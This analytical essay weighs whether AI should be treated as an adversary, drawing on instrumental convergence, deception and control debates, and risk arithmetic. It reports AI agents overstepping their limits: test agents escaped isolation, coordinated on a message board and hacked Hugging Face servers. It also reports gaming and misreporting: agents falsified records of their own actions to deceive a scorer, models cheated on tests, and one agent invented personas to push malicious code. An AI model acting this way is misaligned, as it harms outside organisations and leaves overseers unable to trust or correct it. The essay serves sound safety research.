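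*AI safety mindset* argues that designing safe AI is more like defending a computer against hackers than like building a bridge. An engineer has to find one design that stays up, while a cryptographer has to find one that survives every attack an opponent can think of. Surviving all the attacks so far doesn't prove that a design will survive the next. A system smarter than its designers would test their safeguards in a similar way, because it might find ways to achieve its objective that they hadn't imagined.

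The main example is a machine that performs a dangerous action only if someone enters a 20-character password. Its builder puts it in a fortress and proves mathematically that it answers only yes or no. But the machine checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who measures the delays can find the characters one by one. If the password contained only lower-case letters, he would need at most 520 different guesses, repeated to get reliable timings, instead of up to 20,000 trillion trillion.

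Multiplying the failure rates of the fortress's walls and locks would greatly understate the risk, because this attack bypasses them all. The defender's models in the previous sections had the same weakness when an attacker found a target missing from the list. An AI that understood its own hardware and software better than its designers did might find many routes they had missed.

The analogy supports the claim that a capable AI would be hard to contain if it searched for ways around its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the AI would search for them. *AI safety mindset* grants that an AI will not be an adversary "if everything goes right", and recommends building one that doesn't want to defeat its safeguards rather than relying on containment. It proposes asking whether a system would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything, because if it would, its designers are already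 running a search that they must hope will fail.

Human defenders sometimes succeed against human attackers. According to the same page, good security can force even a major government to send someone to break into a house for files it can no longer read over the internet. Schneier on Security predicts a long-run advantage for defenders, but assumes that both sides have AI. Neither case is much evidence about an AI far more capable than everyone defending against it, including their own AI systems.

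### Does having a goal lead to seeking power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that many different goals would lead an AI to the same intermediate aims, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, is the usual reason for expecting an AI's goals to conflict with ours even if nobody gives it a hostile goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one. A defence would have to show that a typical AI would keep acquiring power until people had none, which is much harder than showing that some extra money or computing power would help with most goals.

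Several theorems try to make precise the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek power. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a system can reach one outcome if people switch it off and nine if they don't, and its goal ranks all ten at random. Its top-ranked outcome is among the nine in 90 percent of cases, so most goals favour staying on. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to some of the early results by the same researcher, concedes that one reported relationship between power and convergence was "a bit tautological", but still defends the underlying idea.

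The 90 percent in that calculation describes a collection of possible goals and may not apply to the goals that training produces. In a forum exchange, Jannes Elstner accepts that Alex Turner's theorems have this limit, but points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that deals more directly with trained agents.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly chosen desires and works out what a rational agent would tend to do. He finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another, which Bostrom had suggested, towards preserving the agent's own desires. But these biases can favour different choices, and Gallow has told critics that he doesn't know which would be stronger in a particular decision. He also asks anyone who rejects the assumption of random desires to say which distribution of desires should replace it.

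Developers arguably choose the distribution of goals when they decide what to train for. Rewarding a system for completing long tasks despite setbacks may favour goals that an interruption would frustrate, while rewarding it for stopping when told to may favour goals that it would not. Which effect is stronger in a particular system cannot be determined from the theorems or the objections to them.

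Other philosophers question individual steps. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must protect its current goal. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. A critic replied in a forum discussion that people will probably build AI with self-protecting preferences anyway, because humans roughly have such preferences and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI without them.

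These objections weaken the case for catastrophe more than the case for calling an AI an adversary. The system that waits for its supervisor to go on holiday needs only a goal of closing the complaints, a prediction that she will reopen them, and the ability to wait. It doesn't need a general goal of gaining power or of preserving its goals forever.

### Safeguards and training

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could act against its developers' intentions, but they call a catastrophe of this kind a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They doubt that an organisation would give important decisions to a system that took its instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would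 have to pass many such tests before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

This is a good reply to the worry about literal-minded machines, but a weaker one to the worry about deception. A system that recognised the errand as a test could obey the traffic laws until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models had shown some deception by 2025. They regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. They would also limit each system's access to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and stop it automatically if it crosses a safety threshold.

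These controls would help whether the AI was malfunctioning or resisting. But a resisting AI could change its methods, so controls that had worked before might stop working. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that controls are enough without aligned goals, and argues against giving speculative risks a low priority. Whether controls are enough depends largely on whether the ability to detect deception grows as fast as the ability to deceive. The next section describes the behaviour of recent AI agents, which is some evidence on this.

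A further objection is that developers shape an AI's motives before it acts, whereas a government can't shape a terrorist's. Developers can reward honesty, test many copies of the system in different situations, and retrain it if it misbehaves. Carlsmith accepts that this makes a difference. He notes that in the familiar comparison between humans and chimpanzees, the chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI develops. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, estimates a less than 1 percent chance that a transformative AI will develop hidden goals and only pretend to share its developers' aims, unless something unusual is done to encourage it.

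Carlsmith is less confident because much of machine learning selects systems by their behaviour and gives developers little direct control over their goals. A system that understood its situation could have many different goals and still behave well in training, since good behaviour might get it released. But he also thinks the best performers may be the systems that really care about what their developers reward. Developers can try to tell the two kinds of system apart by searching for situations that reveal bad goals, or by learning to read goals from a system's internal states.

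Training could therefore make hostile motives much rarer in AI than among people who attack others. But a failure in training may be more widespread than a government's mistake about one recruit, because a developer who misjudges one model may release thousands of copies with the same fault. This would be a common-mode failure, and it would also be adversarial if the copies could plan ways to avoid correction.

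## What AI agents have done when a flaw served their task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models that work through a task on their own, running commands and reading the results. They attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score on their test, though nobody had told them to attack it.

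### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag, and under the instructions, it may use only the flaw it was given. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

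ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible because the target can't be attacked through the given flaw. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

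The agents talked through an internal service that supplied them with software, after some of them started using it as a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

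Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they started several large projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. The scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag.

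About 700 agents took part in the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help everyone cheat. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and took no part.

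In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

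### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents could already calculate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI also calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. But OpenAI's chronology suggests the combination was not so rare. In May, agents in training had been given tasks that depended on files they could not reach, had left notes asking each other for help, and had found a way onto the internet.

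Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, which the site didn't let it set. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

OpenAI has an interest in presenting the attack as unusual. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates when METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Some commenters on the forum thought the terms were far too restrictive and wanted METR to have the kind of access that air-crash investigators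 have.

The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. To read the records, they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' analysis but no lies, and is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

### Which kind of adversary the agents were

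The attack fits a misspecified objective better than it fits the other two routes to adversarial harm described in the previous section. No person directed it, and damaging Hugging Face would not have raised the agents' scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents also anticipated a check by the automated scorer and looked for ways to defeat it, including falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7 percent of the records, all of it in small trials. When the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the scorer, never a human. They were therefore adversaries of the scorer in the full sense, even though they had misunderstood how it worked.

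Events in early July give some evidence of how the agents responded to a changed defence. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI wiped an earlier message board, withdrew a shared password and blocked the route they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet. However, the research model had trained while an earlier board was in use, so its agents may have been repeating a habit as much as responding to the repairs. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents waited or reported that they had lost access.

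With Hugging Face, the agents behaved more like the burglar who tries every door than like a saboteur. One of the main coordinators sought a link between Hugging Face's servers and its own test. It seemed to stop pursuing this when other agents found no link, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. A group that wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage with the same access. By searching for weak points, the agents greatly increased what they could have damaged, but their goal gave them little reason to damage it.

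### Attacks in other tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour later that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

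In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. This is a clearer example of planning around human correction than anything METR found in the Hugging Face attack. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

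The rate of 9 in 43 is less informative than it looks. The runs were not independent, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI can't yet tell how far that agent understood that its targets were real. Some prompts also misled agents into thinking the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

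The programmer Simon Willison found the result unsurprising, noting that AISI had given the agents open internet access and removed the filters. This explains why the agents were able to attack, but the other five models caused no such incidents in the remaining 44 runs. In October, AISI published a follow-up that treats the attack as a failure of alignment, meaning the model's behaviour departed from what its developers wanted.

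Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, all in tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of an adversary, because a model that attacks what it believes is a practice target may be doing exactly the task it was given. They do show that a mistake in test setup can lead a capable attacker to target real organisations.

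AISI later tested models against simulated software maintainers, again with the cyber filters off. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, as NotPetya's makers did. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2 percent of runs OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack when nobody had requested it, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

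In OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol, whereas in AISI's test it misbehaved more than four times as often. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. (Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks.) OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, but accepts that a model's awareness of being tested limits what it can learn from its evaluations. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they may partly reflect Astra's greater skill. Neither rate can safely be applied to a different setting.

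### Cheating that harms nobody

Agents exploit flaws in tests much more often than they attack outsiders. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is prohibited or outside the task's scope. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran 475 cyber tests on each of five models, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 tests per model, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

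The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and AISI found that they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, which let METR study their motives. This would be much harder with a model that didn't write down its reasons.

Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the estimate depended on how it counted the model's cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates how well the model can do the intended task, while counting it as failure leaves out the model's ability to find flaws, which may matter more for safety.

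These results are good evidence that current agents look for flaws that would help them, but poor evidence of how likely extreme harm is, because nearly all of this cheating damages only the test.

### Why the incidents can't yet give an exponent

OpenAI's attack, Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's one make six published cases. Even if all six were in the tail and someone had quantified the harm in each, an estimate of the tail exponent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 80 percent of the estimate. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count the Hugging Face attack as one event or 700.

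The record is selective too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review 9.2 million records from its past tests and found no further cases as severe as its four, but this review was not independent.

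All six cases come from tests with safeguards switched off. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and so few might never have found each other or got as far as the 700 did. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and AISI's two tests show that such rates can change a lot with the setting.

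### Cheaper search for attackers and defenders

People can also deliberately use AI to find flaws. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. On its expert-level tasks, the average pass rate was 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

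Newer models can find unknown flaws in real products. OpenAI says Astra found several in an operating system built to resist attack and combined them to take full control of it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports a sharp increase in ability in tests that included current commercial software with no planted flaws. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but AISI's results support the same conclusion.

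*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although it sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

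Defenders also benefit when agents find flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's software-supply service and helped check the repairs, which should also protect JFrog's other customers. AISI used leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform and published the results three weeks before its July incident. The agents in that incident used internet access that AISI had granted on purpose, so a search for errors would probably not have flagged it.

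Safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their restrictions interfered, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

### Whether AI makes search more unequal

Search lowers the exponent of harm only if b, the exponent of search effort, is below 1, so AI's effect on the tail depends on which attackers gain the most from it. If AI let every attacker examine 1,000 times as many targets and a were 1.5, the largest harms would grow about a hundredfold, but the exponent would stay the same.

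Suppose instead that AI helped the most persistent attackers most, so that someone who used to examine ten times as many targets as a rival now examined 100 times as many. If that pattern held at every level of effort, b would halve. If b started at 1.5, as in the earlier model of merging armed groups, it would fall to 0.75, and the exponent of harm would fall from 1.5 to about 1.1.

Differences in access to models probably don't have this effect. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, an attacker using the best closed model could complete tasks about two to three times as long as one using an open model. That advantage is large, but it is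 a fixed factor.

Differences in attackers' budgets might affect b. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when they have more computing power. An attacker who could buy search effort directly would not need to recruit and train people, so b would depend mostly on how unequal attackers' budgets were. In the Hugging Face attack, agents with larger budgets for reasoning were also more likely to join the message board.

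The message board also let the agents pool their efforts. OpenAI had launched them separately, but once one found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds could use it. METR thinks the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. If groups of agents can grow much larger than groups of human hackers, the largest searches could achieve far more than typical ones.

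But 700 agents don't search 700 times as much as one. Many duplicated each other's work, and the coordinators spent some effort trying to prevent this. Defenders who repair flaws also leave fewer for the most persistent attackers to find. Estimating b would require knowing how many targets each attacker examined before choosing one, and neither OpenAI nor METR published that count for the agents.

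## Whether this sets AI apart from other new technologies

Six incidents can't show how bad the worst AI failure would be, so anyone alarmed about the worst case has to argue from what could happen. But people can argue that way about any invention, because a new vaccine, crop or engine also lacks a record long enough to rule out a heavy tail. If possible extreme harm and the lack of a track record are reason enough to hold back AI, they seem to be reason enough to hold back every other new technology.

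The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the general form of this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein replies that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all and is "literally paralyzing". The economist Tyler Cowen takes a related view of AI in a passage quoted in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accepts that AI could destroy humanity, but calls this a distant possibility "just like every other future" anyone might imagine, and isn't much impressed by it.

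One answer is that inventions differ too much to be judged together. *the technology bucket error* (2023) criticizes people who treat the good record of past technology as settling the matter for AI, since technology is not one thing. That leaves open which differences matter. Carlsmith points out that planes and rockets can be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the adversarial relationship "unique to AI" because other technologies don't resist attempts to limit their effects. Both works use this contrast to explain why AI might be hard to control. To answer the objection, the contrast has to become a criterion under which extreme harm without a track record deserves special alarm only if the technology adds an adversary or makes an existing one more powerful.

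### Seven cases

The table applies the criterion to seven technologies.

| Technology | Passive? | Useful to human attackers? | Chooses its own actions against a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collider | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| Nuclear reactor | Yes | Yes, as a target or a source of weapons material | No |
| Genetically modified crops | Not entirely, since they breed and spread | Slightly | No |
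| DNA synthesis | Yes | Yes, for making pathogens | No |
| Drones | Yes, when a person flies them | Yes | Only if they steer themselves, towards a target a person chose |
| Present AI agents | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| AI with goals opposed to ours | No | Only if it would obey them | Yes |

The Large Hadron Collider is a good test because it is no use to a terrorist, yet critics feared that it might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that there was a minuscule chance it would make dragons that might eat us. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers this kind of reply fallacious, because the critics had described particular mechanisms rather than arguing that quantum mechanics gives everything some chance of happening. A tobacco company could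 use the same kind of reply to dismiss the risk of cancer.

A better reply from physicists was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many of them at higher energies, and the Moon and stars are still there. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how far such arguments can be trusted. One analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of an earlier collider producing dangerous strange matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

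That analysis overlooked the fact that nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The collider raises no concern under the adversary criterion because it has no goals, but we know it is safe because cosmic rays have already produced similar collisions without disaster. Without that evidence, the collider's lack of goals would have been little comfort.

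Reactors and modified crops show more clearly that the criterion leaves out whether harm can spread. Taleb, Read and colleagues use heavy-tail reasoning without any adversary in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They ask whether harm would stay local or spread through a whole system. A reactor accident can be terrible, but they consider its risks well studied and local, so governments can weigh the risks of small-scale nuclear power against its benefits. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. In 2014 such crops made up almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans, so a hidden fault could affect much of the food supply at once. Taleb and colleagues would therefore require near-certainty that modified crops are safe before allowing them.

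They deny that this would paralyse society. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't cause everyone else to do the same, so crossing the road isn't the kind of risk they mean. They also argue that small risks of ruin add up. If each of 10,000 independent inventions had a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37 percent. So an argument may be right even if it applies to inconveniently many technologies.

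But Taleb and colleagues treat total ruin as infinitely bad, so any probability above zero outweighs every benefit. The objection then applies again to any technology whose effects could spread worldwide, however unlikely the disaster. Treating ruin this way also makes experience almost irrelevant. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale for about thirty years. If the yearly chance of disaster were 10 percent, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be only 4 percent. If the yearly chance were one in 10,000, it would be 99.7 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a large risk but weak evidence against a small one, and whether a small risk is acceptable depends on its size.

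Still, asking whether harm spreads identifies epidemics, which the adversary criterion misses. That criterion also misses nuclear accidents, even though both have heavy tails. Anyone who relied on it would have worried too little about a virus leaking from a laboratory by accident.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on opposition alone either, and lists the stakes of error as a separate difficulty. A building that stored a virus able to kill nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, though a bridge need not. Engineers made planes safe partly by learning from crashes, but they can't learn this way from a mistake that keeps spreading. This difficulty would apply to an AI that spread, even if it planned nothing.

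The criterion does better with DNA synthesis. A machine that builds genetic sequences to order is passive, and its own accidents are minor. But someone who wants to make a pathogen could use it, and if sellers check orders for dangerous sequences, he might split his order between several sellers. A long record of harmless orders would be weak evidence about this buyer. Drones are similar, because a small one does little damage when it crashes but can carry a weapon over a wall that would stop a car.

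Almost any technology can serve an attacker, including trucks, fertilizer and email. The September 11 attackers used airliners, yet few people would have wanted to ban airliners in advance. A defender of the criterion could ask how much a technology adds to the largest harm an attacker can do, or how much easier it makes the search for targets. That seems the right question, but the answer is a matter of degree and has to be worked out separately for each technology, so the criterion alone no longer separates AI from other technologies.

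### When the technology does the choosing

A narrower criterion is whether the technology itself chooses actions against the defence. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that at Davos in 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI an agent rather than a tool. He compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. Reactors, crops, DNA synthesis and ordinary drones do not meet this criterion. A drone that steers itself around defences is a borderline case, because it chooses the route but not the target.

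Evolution is also hard to classify under this criterion. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating faster. His program measured each mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test. Ofria then varied the test so that they couldn't easily recognise it, and they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some got through. If the narrower criterion excludes these organisms because they planned none of this, it excludes something that defeated two defences in a row. If it includes them, drug-resistant bacteria should count too, and AI is not the only thing that meets the criterion.

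Harari's knife analogy has a more serious problem, because a knife that always decides to cut salad is harmless. The ability to choose sets AI apart from a reactor, but it is a reason for alarm only if the AI might choose to act against us. The narrower criterion therefore depends almost entirely on the disputed premise that AI would have goals opposed to ours.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong, at least for sufficiently capable systems with goals, but found the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing example outside toy environments. The judgement about empirical evidence now needs some revision, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the one that tried to deceive a software maintainer, chose actions to get past a defence. But they did so to finish a task, and neither case shows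 an AI with a lasting goal of gaining power over people.

A sceptic can object that this argument is circular. Heavy tails were supposed to justify alarm about AI without anyone having to prove that it would turn against us. But when asked why they don't justify equal alarm about tractors, the defender answers that AI, unlike a tractor, might turn against us. The defender then has to show this to justify more alarm about AI than about tractors, and heavy tails add little to the case once that is shown.

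The defender can reply that it is enough to show a reasonable probability that AI would have opposed goals. The philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2023) states the general principle that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. An article in Lawfare reports a widely held view that precaution can be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", even if nobody can quantify the risk. People can still dispute how low the bar should be and what counts as nontrivial.

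### What a 5 percent chance would do

Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it stays passive. Let q be the chance that it becomes an adversary, and suppose that a catastrophe would then be k times as likely. The overall chance is

(1 − q) × p + q × k × p = p × (1 + q(k − 1)).

If q is 5 percent and k is 100, the overall chance is 5.95 times p. About 84 percent of it comes from the adversarial case, so an analyst who studied only the more probable case would miss most of the risk.

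Ord and colleagues instead use the same formula to account for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million.

The table shows how many times larger than p the overall chance becomes.

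| Chance of an adversarial regime (q) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 5% | 1.45 | 5.95 | 51 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 21 | 201 |

These values of q and k are only illustrations, and nobody has measured either. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10, is for a full existential catastrophe, not for q. His probability that AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage must be higher, because that is only one step towards the catastrophe. Wheaton put the chance of hidden goals below 1 percent. If q were that low and k were 100, the overall chance would at most double.

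The multiplier also doesn't measure the size of the risk. Multiplying a risk by six leaves it negligible if it starts at one in a billion, but not if it starts at one in 1,000. The value of k is hard to interpret because it depends on p. Suppose an adversarial AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Then k is 100 if p is one in 1,000, but 100,000 if p is one in a million. In both cases the adversarial regime adds half a percentage point to the overall chance, so it is usually clearer to estimate that addition directly.

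A sceptic can also do the same calculation for corn. If modified crops had a 5 percent chance of some hidden property that made catastrophe 100 times likelier, their risk would rise sixfold too. The formula works for any unknown danger, adversarial or not, so the defender needs a reason to give AI a higher q than corn. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against assuming that a past extreme event implies at least a 1 or 5 percent chance of an unprecedented one orders of magnitude larger. It objects that people who reject every specific story about AI catastrophe often still assign it a general probability of about that size.

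Ord and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that their reasoning would prohibit dropping a pencil. They say nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil would destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. For AI there is at least a proposed mechanism, in which training rewards a system for getting past obstacles and the system comes to treat people as obstacles. Recent agents have shown parts of this behaviour. The mechanism and the observed behaviour justify a higher q for AI than for a pencil or a collider, and probably than for corn, but they don't determine whether q is 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

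Even a high q would not settle whether to hold AI back because, as Sunstein's objection implies, doing without AI has risks too, such as leaving diseases uncured that it might have helped to cure. People could also lower q through better training and k through better defences, without banning AI. If q is 5 percent and k is 100, halving either one cuts the multiplier from about 6 to about 3.5.
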